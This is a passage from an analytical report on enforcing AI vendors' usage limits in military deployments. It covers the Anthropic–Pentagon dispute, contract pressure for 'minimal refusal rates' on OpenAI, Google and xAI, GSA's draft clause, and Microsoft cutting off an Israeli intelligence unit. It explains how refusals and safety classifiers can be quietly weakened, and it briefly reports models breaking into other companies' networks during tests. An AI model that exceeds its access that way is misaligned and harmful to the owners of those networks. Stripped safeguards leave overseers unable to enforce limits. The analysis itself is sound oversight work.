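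The law creates no new right to disclose classified information, so the engineer must also make sure the recipient is allowed to receive it. The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the safest choice, because its hotline can take complaints over classified networks.

Contractors who work for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can also take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. OpenAI says its agreement excludes agencies such as the NSA. That makes surveillance less likely, but it also means that OpenAI's engineers at a combatant command probably could not use this protected route to report it.

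Both laws have a bigger gap in enforcing a usage policy. Section 4701 covers violations of law related to a defense contract, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety, but it does not mention a company's red lines. If the tracking was lawful but broke OpenAI's terms, the engineer would have to argue that breaking the terms was itself an abuse of authority, and might lose. An employer could also argue that a law written for contracts and grants does not cover OpenAI's deal, which is an "other transaction" outside the standard procurement rules.

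It makes more sense for an engineer to report a breach of a red line to OpenAI than to the government, since only the company can enforce its own terms. A company with a facility clearance must have cleared people in charge of the facility and its security, so the engineer would have someone to tell. But that person would also need a reason to know about the project, and the Pentagon might not accept checking a vendor's usage limit as one. The redacted oversight section may settle this. If it doesn't, the executives who can end the contract might not learn of a breach that an engineer knows about.

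If the executives did find out, they still couldn't explain themselves in public, and they might not be able to in court either. *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) concerned a stealth aircraft that the Navy had canceled. The contractors had a plausible defense, but the courts could not hear it without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides in the position they were already in. A ruling like that might suit OpenAI if it had already switched off the service, but it would not establish that the Pentagon had crossed a red line.

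OpenAI also expects to join a working group that the Pentagon planned in March, with AI companies, cloud providers and military officials. The group could be useful for discussing general problems, such as how to label purchased data, but it would be a poor place to report a secret operation because OpenAI's competitors would be there.

### Whether the person who makes it work can police it

An engineer assigned to help the customer has reasons not to raise concerns, because the project's success reflects well on the engineer and the company wants the next contract. Warren points out that the Pentagon's May announcement cited the number of prompts and AI agents as evidence that its adoption of AI was working. By that measure, an engineer who persuaded an office to drop a surveillance tool would make the program look worse.

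The 2025 agreements ask companies to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. She thinks the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies, such as a supposed AI arms race or speculative "existential" dangers. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and asked whether such firms are fit to help build guardrails.

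Her argument about incentives is strong and applies to on-site staff as much as to forecasts. The argument about the break-ins is weaker, because the public knows about them partly through the companies' own reports, which a company that wanted to hide every risk would not have published.

Khlaaf also objects to companies making decisions in warfare at all. She told The Intercept that these are "ultimately state obligations", whether they concern a target or the guardrails on a military's use of a model. Pete Hegseth also rejects a corporate veto, but he wants fewer limits, while Khlaaf wants somebody independent to set and check them. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff could do this. They would have the authority that OpenAI's employees lack, but they would need people who understand the models, many of whom work for the companies.

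Separating customer support from safety work would help somewhat. US law bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, because a firm that hopes to sell consulting may audit less strictly. OpenAI's plan partly separates the two jobs by having engineers help the customer and researchers work on safety. The researchers would be more credible if they could see the evidence without going through the engineers and if they reported to someone with no sales target. OpenAI has not published anything about either point.

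### Anthropic's offer of exceptions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best direct evidence of what happens when a vendor's staff get involved in decisions about use. In his memorandum of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He listed this among the reasons the company had become a threat to national security.

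Michael explained the charge in a court declaration three weeks later. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. It found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the Pentagon's operational decisions in any other way.

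According to poweredbyai.app, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that she or any other Anthropic employee had ever said during the negotiations that the company wanted such a role. The court did not need to decide exactly what anyone said on December 4, and the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A vendor that offers to consider exceptions to a contract's ban will be deciding whether a particular operation may go ahead. Anthropic could sincerely see this as flexibility, while Michael saw a company that wanted officers to phone it in the middle of a fight.

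Michael's practical complaint was reasonable. A commander under attack can't wait for an executive to answer the phone, and the executive would know much less about the situation. But without the offer, the ban would have had no exceptions, so the Pentagon would have been no freer to act. The two sides could have written the exceptions in advance, or let a senior official approve them and inform Anthropic afterward. Either approach would have kept the limit for ordinary cases without involving Anthropic during an operation. But the Pentagon wanted no limit beyond the law, so these changes might not have satisfied it.

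The episode also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI's staff approve individual uses, since the Pentagon was denouncing Anthropic for seeking that role.

### A question about an operation

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive soon afterward, during one of the companies' regular check-ins. Michael later said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its AI in the operation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled the episode as the moment he realized how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic.

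The Pentagon put its relationship with Anthropic under review. Spokesman Sean Parnell told Semafor that the country needs partners willing to help its forces "win in any fight". In the March memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, and that their questions had "further compounded" the company's hostile posture. He added that the company's terms clearly permitted the use.

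The court's account probably concerns the same conversation, though it names neither the operation nor the contractor. It says that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, had moral or legal concerns, or meant something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Dario Amodei had confirmed to the department that the company did not object.

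Amodei said something similar publicly, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". This is compatible with the conversation at Palantir if the executive was only asking a question. A listener might still have heard the question as disapproval, and Palantir had a lot to lose if its supplier withdrew.

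The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic partly because of the question, and that the question had raised the risk of sabotage. The District Court rejected the link between asking a question and a risk of sabotage, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions".

The question was a very mild form of oversight. Anthropic had no logs and no staff watching the operation, so it asked a business partner at a scheduled meeting what its product had been used for. A vendor that can't ask this has no way to learn whether its usage policy is working, yet the question led to a review of the relationship. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of other major AI companies warned that the government's later punishment of Anthropic could "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology.

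The District Court's ruling offers only limited reassurance to company staff working inside a deployment. The court rejected the government's case for treating Anthropic as a saboteur, but confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes. OpenAI could still lose its next contract if one of its engineers asks an awkward question at a combatant command.

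## Pressure for fewer refusals: the OpenAI draft, Google and xAI

The Pentagon has tried to get AI models to refuse fewer requests. A refusal stops a request, at least for the moment, whereas a company engineer on site can at most object. In September 2026 The Intercept published parts of a contract document under which OpenAI would have refined models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to that wording. Google reportedly promised to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Terms like these could remove a limit from a deployed system without a change to the vendor's usage policy.

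### What a refusal rate measures

To measure a refusal rate, an evaluator sends the model a fixed set of prompts and counts how many it declines. A person or a second model has to judge each answer, because many are hard to classify. For example, the model may answer half of a question, or reply so vaguely that the user learns nothing. A classifier may also block the prompt before the model reads it, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to count that as a refusal by the model.

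The choice of prompts matters even more. A model that declines one in a thousand questions from the public could decline one in five from an office that plans airstrikes, so a refusal rate means little unless readers know whose questions were used in the test.

A single rate also combines refusals the vendor wants with refusals nobody wants. Suppose an evaluator tests three versions of a model on 900 prompts that the usage policy permits and 100 that cross a red line:

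| Version | Refusals of the 900 permitted prompts | Refusals of the 100 forbidden prompts | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| Revision A | 0 | 90 | 9% |
| Revision B | 60 | 30 | 9% |

Both revisions halve the refusal rate. Revision A is a better product because it answers every permitted prompt without weakening the limit. Revision B still annoys legitimate users and now answers most of the forbidden prompts.

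In real traffic, forbidden requests are probably much rarer. In the earlier hypothetical deployment, ten of the million daily requests crossed a red line. If the model refused only those ten, its refusal rate would be 0.001%, so a vendor could promise minimal refusals and still keep its red lines. But if the model began to answer all ten, the overall rate would barely change, and a customer or vendor who watched only that number would not notice that the model had stopped enforcing the limit.

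A careful contract would set a maximum refusal rate for permitted prompts and a minimum for forbidden ones, and the two sides would agree on the test prompts. None of the public contract wording does this.

### How a vendor lowers the rate

The most lasting method is further training. The vendor collects prompts that the model refuses without good reason, writes helpful answers to them, and trains the model on those answers. This is slow, but the change persists even when the model runs on a network the vendor can't reach.

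Training can also weaken refusals that nobody meant to change. A model trained to rank targets for an officer to review may also rank them when no officer will review the list, because the prompts look alike. A vendor that retrains a model to refuse less should test it again on prompts it should still refuse.

Changing the model's standing instructions is quicker. Whoever runs an application writes these instructions, and can tell the model that its users are cleared analysts and that discussing weapons is part of their job. The model will probably then decline fewer requests, though it may still decline some. On a classified network, the operator may be a contractor or the Pentagon, and the vendor might never see the instructions.

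A vendor can also loosen the classifiers around the model by raising the threshold for blocking, dropping a category, or logging some requests instead of blocking them. This doesn't change the model, and whoever controls the classifier can do it in minutes.

None of these methods requires a change to the usage policy. Anthropic changed both the training and the policy for Claude Gov, but it could have retrained the model and left the policy alone. Anyone reading the policy would then have seen the same prohibitions as before.

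The names of military versions don't reveal much either. Vincent quotes the Pentagon's announcement that ChatGPT Mil is "tailored to warfighter needs" and offers "a familiar commercial experience", which could describe anything from a new menu to a retrained model. In September 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael compared the models on the Maven Smart System. He told Vincent and other reporters that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". Fewer refusals might be one reason for the preference, but Michael did not mention refusals.

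### The "OpenAI Mission Models" document

The Intercept obtained the disputed document through a public-records lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. It had requested only final, signed contract papers and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the papers the Pentagon released was labeled a draft.

One of them, numbered P00003, was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Its list of deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" on national security problems. It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It gave no figure for "minimal", and the papers don't explain which problems the models would work on or which requests they should stop refusing.

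A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government approved a version of P00003 on February 6, 2026. Both now dispute the Pentagon's initial account of which version they approved.

The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final agreement, and a Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon replied that it was the signed and executed version. The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the attorney told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

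Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, then called the news outlet. He suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped answering. A few days after the first confirmation, the Justice Department attorney wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. There seem to have been no reports of its release by early December 2026.

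OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to require minimal refusal rates. He described the document as an apparent early draft from the Pentagon, and said the Pentagon agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

### What the denials settle

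The Pentagon almost certainly asked for models with minimal refusal rates, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause and Bliss did not deny it. It is much less clear that OpenAI ever accepted the clause. The attorney's confirmation would be strong evidence if it had stood, but the attorney may have trusted the file that the Pentagon supplied.

If the document is a draft, the Pentagon's records officers picked the wrong version and cleared it for release, and the attorney then confirmed it by mistake. This is quite possible in a large bureaucracy, especially if both versions had the same number. The signed version would settle the question, and the Pentagon presumably has it but has not yet produced it. That makes the draft explanation somewhat less convincing, though the government is often slow in such lawsuits.

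The denials also leave some room for a similar term in different words. Bliss ruled out one phrase in "active" contracts. Evans went further, saying OpenAI had rejected the language, which would be misleading if the company had accepted an equivalent. Still, a technical attachment could include a target such as "refuses fewer than 1% of the test prompts" without contradicting the exact words of either statement.

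The February 27 version, which allowed OpenAI's models onto the classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The government blacked out all the text beneath it, as it did with the section on system oversight. The heading shows that OpenAI was still supposed to refine some kind of special model, but the redacted text could contain the old definition, a milder one or none at all.

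Even if OpenAI signed the disputed version on February 6, that version probably did not cover the classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that, almost two weeks later, an OpenAI spokesperson said classified work "would require us to agree to a new or modified agreement". The February 27 text therefore matters more today. The procurement database HigherGov shows that the agreement's end date has moved from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, and that its potential value has risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The record can confirm that the deal continues, but it doesn't include the definition.

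Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is a natural reading, and it is hard to rule out because the definition gives no number. But a model that refused ten forbidden requests in a million would also fit. The definition covers only the models themselves, so OpenAI could have met it and still put a classifier in front of them. The Pentagon would probably have seen that as a trick, so OpenAI was wise to refuse the wording if it wanted to avoid that dispute.

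### xAI's terms for classified work

xAI was the first of Anthropic's rivals to accept the Pentagon's condition. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement in February and that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Until then, Claude had been the only model available on those systems.

No reliable reporting describes any red lines in xAI's agreement or establishes whether xAI must loosen its filters. The company did not respond to Axios or The Intercept. The papers released about xAI and Google have no oversight section, but they also don't include either company's contract for classified networks, so the omission doesn't show what those contracts require.

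According to Axios, xAI was the only leading AI company to make a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI offered only to turn voice commands into digital instructions, not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. This suggests that xAI has fewer objections to weapons work than OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often Grok refuses requests. A company can accept all lawful uses and still deliver a model that refuses some of them because nobody has retrained it.

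### Google's terms for classified work

Google reached its agreement in late April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". The other details come mainly from The Information, the technology news site that broke the story.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a passage, reportedly from the contract, under which the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The passage counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons, which the clause OpenAI published does not do explicitly.

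The wording is otherwise weak. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and a Pentagon lawyer would surely point out that the contract could have used "shall not". The condition at the end may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the contract allows mass surveillance of Americans if a human oversees it appropriately. Human oversight is a sensible condition for a weapon, but it gives much less protection to people under surveillance, who object to the monitoring whether or not an official supervises it.

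Congress could define "appropriate" more precisely. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to keep the approval of AI weapons from becoming a rubber stamp, Axios reports. Five seconds is not long to judge a target, but the rule would give Google something definite to cite, while the reported contract language gives it almost nothing.

The agreement also gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware. Since the Pentagon usually decides what is lawful, Google would have trouble objecting even to a use it considered a clear violation.

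Google probably agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, though the contract is unpublished. The Jerusalem Post reports this commitment, relaying The Information's account from a person familiar with the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, publicly described the same commitment and wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", Fortune (2026) reports. He may have known the terms from inside the company, but he could also have been relying on the news. Google's statement to Axios repeated its opposition to unsupervised mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the part Axios quotes does not mention filters.

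The accounts differ slightly on whether Google must adjust the filters or help adjust them, but none mentions a right to refuse. The term may be less unusual than it sounds, because Google already lets commercial developers loosen some of Gemini's content filters. Those developers still have to follow Google's usage policy, though, while the Pentagon may use Gemini for anything lawful.

If Google has to carry out every such request, its classifiers no longer enforce Google's own limits. Instead, the Pentagon can use them to supervise its own staff, at a threshold it chooses. Google would still learn something from the requests. If an office asked Google to stop a filter from blocking questions about the movements of people in the United States, Google would have a reason to ask why, although it would have no right to an answer.

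OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, so on paper it kept a power that Google gave up. The companies' terms compare as follows:

| Company | General rule for use | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Prohibitions tied partly to existing law and policy | OpenAI claims full discretion | Two published paragraphs, a published amendment and a redacted contract |
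| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" wording, with an exception for appropriate human oversight | Google helps adjust filters on request | News reports that quote the contract, and an employee's post |
| xAI | All lawful use | No known limits | Unknown | A Pentagon official and news reports |

Turner called Google's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which seems fair for the passage that has become public. But Google can still refuse to take part in a project. Tom's Hardware reported that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Leaving was a firmer limit than any known term of its contract, because it didn't depend on how the Pentagon read a clause. It would not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini for a similar project later, though.

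### The draft purchasing clause

For civilian purchasing, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a more direct rule on refusals. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms, including usage policies.

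A vendor could still have refused to do something illegal, because that refusal is not discretionary. A ban on lawful surveillance using purchased data would clearly have been a discretionary policy.

The next sentence exempted vendors from retraining the model or otherwise changing its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to remove filters and instructions that enforced its own policy, but could have left the model's trained refusals alone. This exemption was practical, because retraining is expensive and might affect other customers, but it was also a little inconsistent. Refusals that a vendor trains into a model are still based on the vendor's policy, so a contractor could not have been sure whether they broke the rule.

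The draft would also have made it harder for vendors to detect violations. Its "eyes off" rules allowed people to review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and it used a legal definition of "incident" that concerns information security. An employee would have struggled to justify reading flagged prompts for signs of mass surveillance under either exception.

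Contractors objected to much of the draft, and GSA published a revised version on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA removed both the sentence against refusals and the license for "any lawful Government purpose". The June license covered only the work described in the contract and the features the vendor sold commercially. A vendor whose commercial product included safety filters could therefore have argued that the government was buying the filters too.

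GSA kept the limits on human access to government data. Those limits could matter more than the sentence GSA removed to a vendor that wants to enforce a usage policy. The vendor's filters could still block individual requests, but its staff would have little chance to investigate patterns across requests.

The June version also tightened another rule that could affect refusals. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep AI systems truthful and free of ideological manipulation, while the revision required them to ensure it. The government could test for this at any time, without notice and with its own questions. Pullin and colleagues warn that this has consequences for vendors with built-in content moderation, and advise contractors to record cases in which a model declines a relevant government query. Even without a rule against refusals, a contractor might press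 its supplier to make the model refuse less, out of concern that an official would see a refusal on a politically sensitive subject as bias.

GSA issued the clause on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, as a "deviation", an authorized departure from the usual procurement regulations. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause incorporated some of the public comments. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that it would take effect on October 19 and included changes that industry groups had requested. GSA is therefore unlikely to have restored the March sentence on refusals, which was among the provisions that had worried contractors most. Some people who had commented on the earlier drafts were relieved but still had concerns about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will (2026), in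 *‘Hallelujah’*.

The clause is for contracts that GSA administers, so it would not ordinarily govern the Pentagon's own agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The March draft is still evidence of what part of the government wanted, and the revision shows that vendors and contractors could get such a term removed when they objected together. At the Pentagon, Anthropic objected mostly alone, and its rivals were ready to replace it.

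### The case for fewer refusals

The Pentagon argues that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose. It wants to keep full flexibility and not be restricted over the companies' warnings about unreliable AI in weapons, The Jerusalem Post reports.

There is also a practical argument for fewer refusals. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it declined. Refusing a member of the public is sensible, but choosing targets is part of an air force's lawful work, and a model that always declined would be useless for it. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention caused a similar problem. An unexpected refusal is especially harmful in a military operation because staff who rely on the model may not have time to find another way to do the work.

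This is a good argument for removing refusals that nobody intended, as in Revision A, but a much weaker one for removing refusals that the vendor chose and told the customer about in advance. Staff can plan around a known limit, as they do with an aircraft's range. The Pentagon's real objection to such a limit is that a company shouldn't set it.

A contract that rewards low refusal rates could also make a model less reliable. If an analyst asks a model to identify a vehicle in a blurred image, the model should say that it can't tell. An evaluator might count this unanswered request as a refusal, and a vendor under pressure to lower the rate might train the model to guess. The analyst would get more answers, but some would be wrong, with no easy way to tell which. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to count refusals on principle separately from replies that the evidence is too poor to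 give an answer.

Khlaaf thinks that limits in war are a state's responsibility. She objects to Google's terms because they may leave the Pentagon with weak safeguards, and to OpenAI's claim to full discretion because a private company would decide how a military may act.

Her position is coherent, but it doesn't cover the period before a legislature or an independent body sets the rules. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Until it does, each refusal that a vendor removes will probably leave the decision to the Pentagon alone. A company's refusals therefore have some value even to people who would prefer that Congress had set the limits.

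Congress could reduce the need for them by requiring tests before the government awards a contract, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. Independent evaluators could then report separately how often a model refuses lawful military work and how often it refuses unlawful work. These figures would show whether achieving "minimal refusal rates" had also made the model less likely to refuse unlawful work, though not how the Pentagon later uses the model.

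## Microsoft and the Israeli military: a vendor cuts off service

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off service to an Israeli intelligence unit for breaking its usage policy. Its standard terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, but the company learned of the violation from the press, even though it ran the data centers the unit was using. As far as the public record shows, none of the Pentagon's AI suppliers has cut off a US military unit for the same reason.

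### The calls on Azure

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two outlets that cover Israel and the Palestinian territories, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

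The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and, according to the reporters' sources, won support for a separate, customized area within Azure. Israeli sources summed up the goal as "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy services from Microsoft.

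Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians on its services. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed any data for it, but Microsoft's own findings soon contradicted this.

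### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen almost 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to Fortune. In response to the report and to employee protests, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

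Microsoft warned in the announcement that it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Those gaps don't explain why the first review missed an archive in Microsoft's own data centers. A likelier explanation is that the reviewers did not know what to look for. The August article identified a particular unit, a type of file and a country. Microsoft called the new allegations "precise" and opened a second review on August 15, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

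On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* mentions the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but Smith did not name the products. Covington's factual findings did not change after that, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026.

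Microsoft has never said it confirmed that the files were phone calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft's staff nor Covington's opened them, so the investigation could not establish what the ministry had stored or how the military used it. In a later statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft was firmer than in Smith's letter, saying that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service".

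Microsoft thus acted on circumstantial evidence, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The summary doesn't include an answer, but the services stayed off. Cutting off a customer that can't or won't explain its use is a practical way to enforce a limit without reading secret files. This approach would be unfair to a customer with a lawful secret it couldn't share, though the ministry could move its data elsewhere.

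### What Microsoft could see

Smith wrote that the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He did not mention any alert from an automated monitor. Microsoft treats customers' content as private and says it does not open that content in this kind of investigation. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

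A cloud provider in this position knows little more than what it bills for, including how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it buys. These records can support an accusation but would rarely prompt one. A film studio or a hospital system could also have a very large storage bill, and a military has many innocent reasons to keep video and satellite images.

Even this clue depended on the unit storing audio. People speak about 9,000 words in an hour, which takes up around 50 kilobytes as English text. Transcripts of 200 million hours would fit into about 10 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the space used in the Netherlands. If the unit had transcribed the calls on its own machines and uploaded only the text, its storage bill would have looked normal. Its bill for AI services might still have looked unusual, since a model would have had to process almost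 two trillion words. But the unit could have kept that bill small too by searching the text with ordinary software and giving a model only the interesting parts.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's records showed. According to +972 Magazine, a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day, and some of them had served in it. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was. But the executives heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files, and the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft's statement that it did not know could still be true if people in Israel guessed and never told headquarters.

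Headquarters apparently suspected something similar. In spring 2026 it sent a team to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the ministry, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. The article reports a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The investigation also covered units other than 8200. The subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left at the end of May, and Globes reports that several managers responsible for governance left too. Neither Haimovich nor Microsoft linked his departure to the investigation, according to ArcaMax, and Microsoft's June summary does not mention it. The evidence that local staff failed therefore comes from press reports of claims made inside the company, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

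The Decoder, citing The Guardian, adds that the investigators asked whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers at the Pentagon could face a similar conflict if they came to believe in the mission of the unit they work with.

### The cut-off and the move to another provider

An Azure subscription is an account under which a customer groups and pays for services. Microsoft could disable only some of the ministry's subscriptions, cutting off one unit while still serving the rest. Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing, including AI tools for analysis, according to Israel Hayom (2025). Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other software and cloud services and helping to protect the country's networks. Ending a whole contract, the remedy OpenAI cites in its Pentagon agreement, would be far less precise.

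No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former Microsoft employees, welcomed the decision as unprecedented but complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Microsoft also cut off service too late to stop the unit from moving its data. The unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes in the Dutch data center and hurriedly moved them after the August article, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft announced the cut-off fifty days after the article. That is quick for a legal investigation of a foreign ministry, but a single 100-gigabit-per-second network connection could in principle carry 8,000 terabytes in about a week. To prevent the move, Microsoft would have had to freeze a military customer's files based on a newspaper report. It would then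 have had to decide what to do with intelligence data that belonged to another government.

It is less certain where the data went than that it left the Netherlands. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered Ynetnews's questions about this. In its summary, Microsoft says only that, according to public reporting, the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud.

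Rebuilding the system elsewhere must have taken the unit some time and money. One person familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure, although others said the military could not hold so much data on its own machines. There is no evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft's stated aim was only to keep its own services from being used for it, and the cut-off probably achieved that for the subscriptions it covered.

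Microsoft has lost business since the cut-off. By May 2026, Globes reported, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The cut-off was only one cause of the loss. According to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026), government ministries were already moving to Amazon and Google because they had won the national cloud contract, and the Finance Ministry had decided to replace Microsoft's Office programs with Google's.

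### Protests and new rules

Employees had pressed Microsoft for months before it acted. They interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference in May 2025, and in August protesters broke into Smith's office. Microsoft fired two employees afterward. In July, 59 shareholders also filed a proposal that would have required Microsoft to report on whether its checks could detect customers' human rights abuses, according to *Risky Business*, a briefing in support of the proposal.

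Microsoft says the protests helped bring about its first review, but the archive came to light only through the journalists' sources. The protests continued after the cut-off. When Haimovich left, No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its conduct, The National (2026) reports. Around the start of July 2026, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to use their power, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026).

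Microsoft announced five changes in June 2026. It is tightening the reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts, and it will revisit its policies when a war or a change in a project alters the risks. It promised employees clearer guidance on acceptable use and set up a channel, called Trusted Technology Review, where they can report concerns anonymously. It is also reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

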